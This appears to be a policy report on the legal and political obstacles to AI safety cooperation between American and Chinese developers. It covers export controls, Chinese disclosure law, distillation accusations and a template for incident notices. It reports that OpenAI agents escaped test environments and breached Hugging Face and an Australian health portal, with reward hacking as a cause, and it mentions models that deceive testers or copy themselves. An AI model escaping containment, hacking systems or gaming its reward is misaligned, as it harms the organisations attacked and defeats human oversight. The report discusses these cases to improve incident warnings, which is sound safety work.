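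*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. AI companies also sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). There is no public sign that either has become law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

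### American export control

The Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. An American engineer who emails a controlled chip design to Beijing has exported it. If she explains the design to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco, the regulations usually treat that conversation as an export to China too (a "deemed export"), unless he is a permanent resident of the United States.

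Developers can share most knowledge about AI safety with China without a licence because the US Commerce Department has not put it on its control list. Some safety tests are exceptions because of their subject. For example, a developer that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and these may contain controlled information. Information about some hacking techniques may also be controlled, but the rules make exceptions for reporting a flaw to people who can fix it and for responding to a cyber incident.

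Export regulations generally don't cover published information, including papers, talks at open conferences, public websites and openly published model weights. They also exclude basic research that scientists intend to publish and are free to share. Anthropic could therefore post a new testing method online, and DeepSeek could use it the same day. If Anthropic sent the method only to DeepSeek, it would have to check whether it needed a licence.

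#### What does an entity listing forbid?

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, saying that the company's research helped to modernise China's military. Anyone sending Z.ai an item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence, which the department normally refuses. The requirement applies to chips, software and ordinary unpublished technical information that other Chinese companies could receive without a licence.

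The listing does not forbid Americans to meet Z.ai's staff, read its papers or use its models. Amazon can offer Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its customers because doing so doesn't require Amazon to send Z.ai any technology.

Suppose Amazon's engineers found a way to make GLM-5.3 give instructions for producing a pathogen. They could probably tell Z.ai that the problem existed, but a detailed report on how to fix it might count as technology and need an export licence. Amazon could avoid the licence by publishing the report, but attackers could then use it against every copy of the model that people had already downloaded.

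A listing can also complicate talks with groups of Chinese institutions. In March 2025 the department listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA. An American developer might therefore need a licence to send unpublished technical results to the whole association. Working on common standards is easier because, since 2024, a broader exception has let American companies share many kinds of less sensitive technology, even with listed companies, while developing a standard intended for publication.

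Export rules for frontier models can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced licence requirements for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned the plan that May. In 2026, however, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for 18 days, according to Just Security. A company that planned to let a Chinese rival test an unreleased model would have to allow for new controls at any time.

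#### Two recent restrictions

The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The rule does not restrict conversations between companies, but it could affect joint testing, because a neutral laboratory in Singapore might need a licence for its chips and might not be able to let a Chinese developer run models on them.

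The October 2026 order that removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems also bars civilian agencies from buying its products, because of risks to data security and supply chains, according to Global Times. Private companies may still test DeepSeek's models or talk to its engineers. But those that sell to the government must now keep DeepSeek's software out of what they supply, and their lawyers may prefer that they avoid DeepSeek altogether.

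### Chinese data and secrecy law

Chinese law also puts private exchanges at a disadvantage. A company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" or the personal data of more than a million people abroad. Smaller transfers of personal data can require a standard contract or a certificate. Since 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them to or have published a notice saying so. A summary of test scores should therefore cause few problems. Logs of a real incident are harder to share because they can contain users' private conversations.

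China's state secrets law is harder to predict, because it covers science and technology and officials decide what is secret. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has also covered other documents and data related to "national security and interests". An engineer at Alibaba could reasonably wonder whether that includes a report on how well an unreleased model can attack power grids. Asking the authorities first would be safe, but it would make a quick warning to a foreign rival almost impossible.

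The clearest rules concern software flaws. Since 1 September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of finding them. If the flaw is in someone else's component, the company must also tell the component's maker immediately. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. The ministry passes these reports to a police-run notification centre and the national computer emergency team.

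#### The Log4j case

Log4j is a free software component that records what happens inside programs written in Java. Companies all over the world used it, often without knowing, because it was part of other software. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing the line into a chat box or login form. Log4j would treat the text as an instruction to fetch code from the attacker's computer, and the server would run that code.

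On 24 November Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Security researchers normally report flaws privately so that maintainers have time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. On 8 December Chen warned Apache that people in Chinese security chat groups were already discussing the details, and urged the volunteers to hurry. Apache had released a fix by 10 December, but attackers were already using the flaw.

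The ministry learned of the flaw on 9 December from another security organisation, 15 days after Apache did. Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats, because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and promised to follow the rules better.

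The ministry objected to learning of the flaw so late, not to Alibaba Cloud helping foreigners. The 2021 rules allowed the company to tell Apache, and probably required it to. The penalty was mild, with no reported fine. Still, every Chinese security team could see that the government might punish it for following normal international practice without also informing the state.

#### What does this mean for flaws in AI models?

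If DeepSeek found a software flaw in an OpenAI product, it could warn OpenAI but would be wise to tell the ministry at about the same time. It could not also send the details to Anthropic or Google before public disclosure, because neither company makes the product. A Chinese member of a body like the Frontier Model Forum would therefore have trouble warning all the other members early.

If an American developer such as Anthropic told DeepSeek about an unpublished flaw in DeepSeek's software, the Chinese government would probably hear of it within two days, perhaps before anyone had fixed it. If Anthropic's own products had the same flaw, Anthropic might fear that Chinese intelligence would use the report to attack them. It would then have a reason to fix its own software before telling DeepSeek, even if this left DeepSeek's users exposed for longer.

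It is unclear how far these rules apply to problems specific to AI. A bug in the program that runs a model is an ordinary software flaw, but a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety training may not count as one, because the program is working as designed. The rules also don't settle how to classify a model that deceives its testers. Chinese developers would be freer to warn foreign rivals if the ministry said which of these problems it wants them to report and whom else they may tell.

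Serious incidents have stricter deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, a company that runs an ordinary network must report a relatively major cyber incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines do not themselves forbid warning a foreign company, but they make it likely that the Chinese government will hear first.

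### Which acts are lawful?

The table shows how these laws apply to exchanges between an American and a Chinese developer. "Settled" means the main rule is clear, though details can change the answer. "Unclear" means companies would need legal advice or official permission.

| Act | Competition law | American export control | Chinese data and secrecy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Settled: low risk | Settled: generally no licence | Settled: lawful if it contains no secrets, restricted data or unpublished flaws |
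| Sharing test results privately | Settled: low risk without prices or release plans | Settled: unpublished technology for a listed company needs a licence. Unclear: which results count as technology | Unclear: results on weapons or cyber abilities may be sensitive |
| Warning of an incident | Settled: low risk for technical details | Settled: usually no licence for an unlisted company. Unclear: detailed warnings to a listed one | Settled: serious incidents go to the authorities, and details of unpublished software flaws only to the maker abroad. Unclear: misbehaviour by a model |
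| Testing a rival's public model | Settled: low risk | Settled: anyone may test published weights. Unclear: private technical feedback to a listed company | Settled: software flaws follow the 2021 rules. Unclear: flaws in a model's safety training |
| Exchanging access to unreleased models | Unclear: it may reveal abilities and release plans | Settled: sending weights to a listed company needs a licence. Unclear: remote access | Unclear: a Chinese developer would probably seek approval |
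| Agreeing to pause | Settled: high risk in the US, the EU and China without official protection. Unclear: whether a safety defence would work | Settled: the promise itself needs no licence. Unclear: technical proof of compliance | Unclear: how much proof a company may send abroad |

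## Why do the two sides mistrust each other?

American and Chinese developers could share more about safety than they do, even under these laws. They hold back largely because they mistrust each other. American developers accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through fake accounts. Chinese developers complain that the United States denies them chips while urging them to be careful. The two sides also rank the dangers of AI differently, although the difference is shrinking.

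### American accusations of copying

It is normal for developers to distill their own models, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions. American developers object when a competitor secretly distills their models in violation of their terms of service.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House of Representatives committee on China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

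Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against three Chinese developers. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills it tried to copy | How Anthropic identified it |
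|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies | Shared payment methods and timing; data traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Technical traces, and timing that matched its product plans |

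Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The developers sent many variations of the same request and collected the answers as training material. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces step-by-step examples for another model to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

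The US government soon took up the complaint. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 and used restricted Nvidia chips, as the Russian news site The Insider reported in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

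On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The six include most of the Chinese developers that an American company would need to talk to about catastrophic risk.

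Two days later Anthropic made a different accusation, that Moonshot had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. In one case Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 requests, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer had uploaded Chinese surveillance data, including video from cameras outside military facilities, without knowing it would reach an American company. If this is true, Moonshot misled its own users as well as Anthropic. Chinese officials might conclude that data sent to an American model can end up in a public report.

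### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic's account is detailed and plausible. A company can see which accounts share a payment method or send synchronized requests, and Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it matched accounts to companies. The agencies may have relied partly on data from the same American companies, so their accusation may not independently confirm Anthropic's.

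The agencies also got at least one date wrong. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use. These slips don't disprove the accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

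The amounts alone don't show that distillation was the core of Chinese development. The agencies cite billions of tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that. But small amounts of good data can matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples from R1 were enough to give smaller models much of its reasoning ability. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are more than four times as many, so they could have improved its models considerably.

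The evidence about Kimi K3 is more disputed. Soon after its release, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model can also pick up the habit from the many conversations with Claude posted online. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers objected that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

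Several Chinese developers probably used disguised accounts to distil American models, but it is much less clear how much of their progress this explains.

#### What do the accused say?

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when the trade news site TechInformed covered the story, and in September Moonshot declined to comment on the claim about customers' requests. American developers therefore have only their own account of what happened, and the companies' silence doesn't confirm it.

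China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the security agencies the day after their accusation. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) contains a translation. The ministry called the accusation baseless and defended distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, but most of its reply attacked American motives. It accused the United States of double standards, of protecting a monopoly on computing power and of using security agencies to serve a few companies' business. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. It did not address the fake accounts. Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

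The ministry based the charge of double standards on American companies' own reports of distilling Chinese models. The charge is only partly fair, because developers that publish open weights usually allow others to build on them, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. But it is still awkward for American developers to complain about unauthorised use, because they trained their own models on huge amounts of text without the writers' consent. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

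Anthropic also argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This may be true, since a developer that collects only the original's useful answers doesn't collect its refusals. But Chinese developers can add their own safeguards, and users can remove any safeguards from an open-weight model. Copying probably affects catastrophic risk mainly by spreading dangerous abilities sooner.

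### Bans on Chinese users

Anthropic cites "national security reasons" for not selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It fears that an authoritarian government could use such models for cyber attacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. It has also given a broader explanation, "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI does not offer its models in China either. In mid-2024 it began to block Chinese developers who had been using them anyway, saying only that it did not support access from their region.

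China's Ministry of Commerce regards such restrictions as unfair terms that American companies impose because of their strong market position. But China restricts access too. Developers must register most new AI models with the government and pass a series of tests before releasing them to the Chinese public, so American chatbots would face a barrier even if their developers lifted the bans.

The bans also make it harder for the two sides to check each other's models. An American researcher can download Kimi K3 and test it, but a researcher in Shanghai can't simply buy access to Claude. The security agencies worsened this problem by advising American companies to "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers. Many automated safety tests look like distillation because both involve thousands of similar requests, so a Chinese tester who reached Claude through a reseller couldn't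 be sure its answers were unaltered.

### Chinese complaints about chips and blacklists

The best recent account of Chinese complaints comes from interviews at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, published them in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The report doesn't give the number of interviewees or name most of them, and Chinese participants had an obvious reason to tell American visitors what they wanted from Washington. The interviews can show which complaints are common but not how many developers share each one.

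Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, heard from his contacts that export controls and entity listings had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. Their most frequent request was for the US government to take companies off its blacklists, which they presented as an easy way to show goodwill. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against listings they considered unjustified, while Huawei had accepted its own as permanent.

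Chinese developers still depend heavily on American chips. Engineers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. Developers therefore trained their most capable models mostly on Nvidia chips that they accessed through partners outside China. American rules now restrict this access further. The developers' engineers also spent time adapting models to Chinese chips.

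#### Is safety a cover for American dominance?

Many Chinese observers suspect that American appeals to safety are a way to keep China behind. George Chen, a consultant whom Lim and Kok interviewed, said that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. American statements give this suspicion some support. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Anthropic says it supports export controls to maintain America's lead. On the day the agencies made their accusation, Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", according to WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

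But people can sincerely fear both advanced AI and a Chinese lead in it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public, which is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back China. The company's safety concerns are probably real, although it clearly also wants to win.

Graylin and colleagues cite July reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. But heads of Chinese developers said at the conference that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. If Beijing imposes such controls, its complaints about American ones will be less convincing.

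#### Do chip controls reduce safety testing?

Several people told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more computing power, because a shortage makes developers more likely to cut corners on safety. A shortage could plausibly have this effect, since thorough tests of an AI agent can require thousands of long runs, and a developer with few chips may prefer to use them for training or for paying customers.

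However, a developer short of chips still chooses how to divide them. One that uses 2% of its computing power for safety tests could double its testing by giving up another 2% elsewhere. If it had more chips, it might use them all for more capable models, which would need more testing. The Future of Life Institute's grades are another reason for doubt, because xAI and Mistral AI face no such chip controls but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. A lack of chips may limit how much Chinese developers test, but it doesn't explain why they publish so few of the results they have.

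Graylin reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, not as a research priority of their own. If so, extra computing power would lead to more safety testing mainly when the Chinese government required it.

### Do the two sides fear the same things?

Part of the disagreement comes from language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials have often used it to mean public order and social stability. An American who proposes cooperation on "AI safety" may mean preventing a model from escaping human control, while a Chinese official may think first of politically sensitive content.

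Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in September 2026 that the Chinese have "a different set of worries". Leading American developers work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and some of their leaders think it could soon become too fast for people to control. Chinese developers work on it too, but they have less computing power and believe such rapid progress is still far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI.

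China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which came out the same month, seems to contradict this. It is the latest version of a guide that a national standards committee first issued in 2024. It covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, which are much the same dangers that worry Anthropic and OpenAI.

The framework and Chan's argument can both be right, because an official can consider a danger serious enough to list and still expect it to be decades away. The framework also doesn't require developers to test for these dangers, so it is better evidence of what its drafters know about than of what the government considers urgent. Fear of runaway AI varies a lot among people in China.

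Chinese officials have begun to speak openly about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American models that had broken out of their tests. Cyber attacks worry officials more directly. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the head of China's main security agency gave a rare public warning that AI-led attacks could threaten critical infrastructure. But Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said the working definition of safety was still security and control of information. Graylin thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks would interest Beijing more than proposals about runaway AI.

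Chinese scientists are closest to the American developers' view. Some helped draw up red lines against self-copying and deception at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks. At the Shanghai conference, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, described tests that continue throughout a model's life and cover what agents do with their tools.

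Leaders of Chinese AI companies seem less worried. Chan finds no founder of a Chinese AI company who has warned of human extinction the way Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015. Zhang Peng of Z.ai is a partial exception because he signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Graylin heard Chinese developers define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and describe it as one long-term goal among several. Someone who thinks of it this way has less reason to expect a sudden loss of control than someone who imagines a rapidly improving superintelligence.

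Engineers are the hardest group to judge. Graylin says loss of control over AI was largely not a priority for developers and their staff found the existing rules a burden. But he spoke to people who chose to meet him at a large public event, and engineers who worry about such dangers may not tell a foreign visitor.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw more change than Graylin did. He considered Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of institutes that test models and study severe risks. Their accounts are compatible because Triolo writes mainly about these institutes and Graylin about the companies. But the institutes have shown little sign of authority over the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to a DeepSeek or Alibaba model before its release.

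Americans don't all fear the same things either. The US security agencies warned in their advisory that distillation could strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. Chan thinks China has the same fear about American AI. Security officials in both countries may therefore have more in common with each other than with a developer who worries about runaway AI, though what they share is mainly fear of the other country.

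Disagreement about how soon a takeoff might happen limits what the two sides can agree on at first. A Chinese developer that thinks a takeoff is distant has little reason to slow down for it. But it doesn't have to share Amodei's fears to want to stop terrorists from using its model, or to want a warning when an American AI agent breaks into its servers.

### Which causes could companies remove?

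Companies could settle some of the facts about distillation. Anthropic could let a neutral expert examine its records, and Moonshot could explain where it got the training data for Kimi K3. American developers could also give selected Chinese safety researchers supervised access to their models, with usage limits too low for distillation. This would answer part of the complaint about access bans without opening the Chinese market. Chinese developers could publish the safety test results they already have, which would make it easier to believe that they take the risks seriously.

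Some of the mistrust is caused by governments, and companies on either side can't remove those causes. OpenAI can't lift export controls or take Z.ai off the Entity List, and Z.ai can't guarantee that the Chinese military won't use its models. Chinese participants in Shanghai also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and no promise by an American company could change that. Washington announced new chip restrictions three days before the November meeting in Shenzhen, which probably deepened the doubt.

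Graylin suggests that Washington take a few less sensitive companies off its blacklists on a trial basis, with conditions. Critics could object that China would gain real technology and the United States only goodwill. He answers that Washington could reverse the step and that the trial would give it something new to verify. His proposal would be strongest if each company had to do something useful for safety in return, such as publishing tests for biological and cyber risks. The US government could also test Chinese developers' complaint about computing power by licensing some for safety tests alone. If they used it and published the results, the complaint would become much more credible.

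Some of the mistrust comes from conflicts of interest that better communication can't resolve, because both sides already understand them well enough. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and each fears what the other's military could do with it. The companies also compete for the same customers. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap Chinese models could take part of its business even if their developers never distilled anything.

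Rivals can cooperate despite mistrust. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement because neither wanted a war to start by accident. It set rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks between their ships and aircraft. Graylin cites it as a precedent for AI because both sides expected to remain adversaries.

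## What can rivals share safely, and how can they check each other?

American and Chinese developers can most safely share rules and procedures, because these reveal little about how to build a better model. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, since a good test also shows how to bring those abilities out. Developers can check each other's published models by downloading and testing them. They can learn much less about a rival's unreleased models unless the rival gives someone access.

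### Which kinds of safety work carry the least risk?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited too, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about American weapons.

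Bucknall and colleagues cite this case and ask which kinds of technical AI safety work rivals could share today. They consider four risks:

- The work could make AI more powerful everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. To study how AI might attack power grids, for example, each country might have to describe its own grid.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

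The table shows how they rate four areas of work.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

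Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. They are the safest to share because they mostly record what all parties already know. Companies could agree on how an outsider should check the security of model weights without describing their own defences. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour themselves.

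Verification, which means checking a claim about a model or a data centre, is also well suited to cooperation between rivals because the parties can decide in advance which facts to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of limited resolution. A partner could still build a hidden flaw into a shared checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

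Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers often try to bring out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Tests about weapons also contain specialist knowledge that governments want to keep secret. Rivals could more easily share tests for false or biased answers, or compare the systems that monitor a model while it works.

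Shared infrastructure is riskiest when it includes computers, because a partner could use them to train a dangerous model. Sharing testing software such as Inspect, which British and Chinese testers both use, is much less risky.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and all 22 researchers work at Western institutions. A Chinese panel might consider verification more dangerous, because an inspector in a data centre could learn which restricted American chips a company uses. The paper also doesn't rate the benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, so sharing them may also do little good. Sharing tests for dangerous abilities is riskier, but without such tests a developer can't know whether its models have those abilities.

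### On which topics do the two countries already agree?

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in their 44 American and Chinese documents. They read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the type of risk or governance they discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled any differences by discussion.

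| Agreement | Risks | Ways of dealing with them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain | Testing models; red-teaming; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
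| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on computing power and data; trial projects |

The strong agreement is mostly on subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. On dangerous capabilities, where agreement is moderate, the two sides have looked for different things. CAICT tested Chinese models on hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The Biden administration wanted to know whether a model made a weapon easier to build than the internet alone did. A model that never gave a forbidden recipe but corrected a user's laboratory mistakes might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

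The study provides little evidence about American companies. Only three of its 14 American documents came from companies, and these supplied 22 of the 189 American passages. Most of the other passages came from the executive branch, including many from an order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a different forum for each topic. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep model weights away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would cover reliability and red-teaming for ordinary commercial products. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on labelling AI-generated media, would include Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them. Scientists would discuss how to use AI to test other AI systems.

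Both papers support joint work on technical standards, protection for model weights and ways to identify AI-generated content. Siddiqui is a lead author of both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bucknall and colleagues consider common standards for reporting incidents low-risk, but Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on disclosing information about AI systems. Developers could therefore share incident reports fairly safely but might struggle to agree on what to put in them.

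In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that rivals share how they look for dangers but not what they find. Suppose both countries want to know whether a model helps amateurs with dangerous biology. They could discuss how to run the experiment in a secure laboratory and which harmless task could stand in for making a pathogen. They would not reveal which prompts got the most help from the model, or the level of biological knowledge at which its help becomes dangerous. Knight and Singer would also allow discussion of content filters and other safeguards outside the model, but not of methods that require access to its inner workings.

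This rule helps in planning a meeting, but the distinction isn't always clear. Advice on how to test a model well can include techniques that make it perform better. Sometimes a rival needs to know the finding itself, as when one company discovers a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals) that works on everyone's models.

### What should an incident warning contain?

Incident warnings are the clearest exception to Knight and Singer's rule, because they are useless unless they describe what the developer has found.

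Two events in 2026 show how late information about AI incidents can arrive. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The Indian Express reported that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

From June to August, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so only better monitoring, not a reporting rule, could have shortened that delay. OpenAI then took at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, to tell the Australian government. An agreed deadline could have cut that to one day.

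Bucknall and colleagues note that a reporting standard would have to specify how serious an incident must be and who should receive which information. It should also specify when the reporting period begins. If it begins only when a developer is certain, the developer can delay the notice by continuing to investigate. It would be better for developers to send a short notice within a day of seriously suspecting their own model, and correct the notice later.

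The table outlines a notice reporting that an AI agent has broken into another organisation's computers. Developers could send this notice directly to each other, and governments could use the same form in their official incident channel.

| Field | What to include | What a company would withhold, and why |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | What the agent did, when it began, whether it was in a test or in normal use, and how sure the developer is | The name and abilities of an unreleased model, which would reveal product plans |
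| Systems reached | The type of system, and the affected software and version | The victim's name and any stolen data, to protect privacy and avoid inviting further attacks |
| Containment | Whether the agent is still running, and whether it copied itself or took any passwords | Details of the developer's own defences, which would help intruders |
| What to look for | Internet addresses, account names and file names the agent used, with dates | Working attack code for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
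| Probable cause | How the agent got out, and what it seemed to be trying to achieve | Training methods and exact prompts, which could help a rival or let someone repeat the attack |
| Contact | Someone who answers at any hour, and the time of the next update | Names of other staff, who could become targets |

The victim should receive more information than the developer's rivals, including a list of the data the agent accessed. Companies could abuse the right to withhold details by treating every embarrassing fact as a trade secret, so each notice should state what kind of information was withheld and why. Recipients can then ask for it once the danger has passed.

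The cause of an incident may be the most useful detail for another developer. According to Colville, OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. Reward hacking is when a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Chinese developers have the same problem. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If OpenAI explained how its agents got out of their test environment, Alibaba could look for similar gaps in its own.

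Recipients don't have to trust the sender completely. If a notice lists internet addresses, DeepSeek's engineers can search their own records for them, and a false alarm would waste only a few hours of their time. A malicious sender could do more damage by including a program for the engineers to run, so notices should contain only text.

Chinese developers are less certain to send such notices. Chinese law would often require them to leave out details of unpublished software flaws. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, expects Beijing to withhold information after a major incident, as it did with COVID-19, according to the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Developers could prepare for this by exchanging notices about minor incidents first. A company that had done so ten times without trouble would find it easier to get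 permission to send one about a major incident.

### Can either side verify anything?

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, rejects agreements with China, arguing that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He said this made AI different from nuclear weapons in the Cold War (interview quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Sacks is right that no outsider can currently confirm that a Chinese or American company isn't secretly training a dangerous model. But he was discussing a slowdown, which is the hardest case, and much other cooperation requires little or no verification. The United States did not need to inspect Soviet weapons before sharing the design of permissive action links, because it gained if the Soviet Union used them and lost little if it didn't. The same is true of sharing a method for keeping AI agents inside their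 test environments.

Cold War rivals also had to develop their verification methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check compliance with limits on nuclear tests. Rivals can do this work before they trust each other or agree on any limits.

Before the September summit, the state-linked Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian raised an objection similar to Sacks's, writing that the United States must first show that safety rules work on its own companies. Chinese testers could hardly check this themselves, because they have little access to the leading American models.

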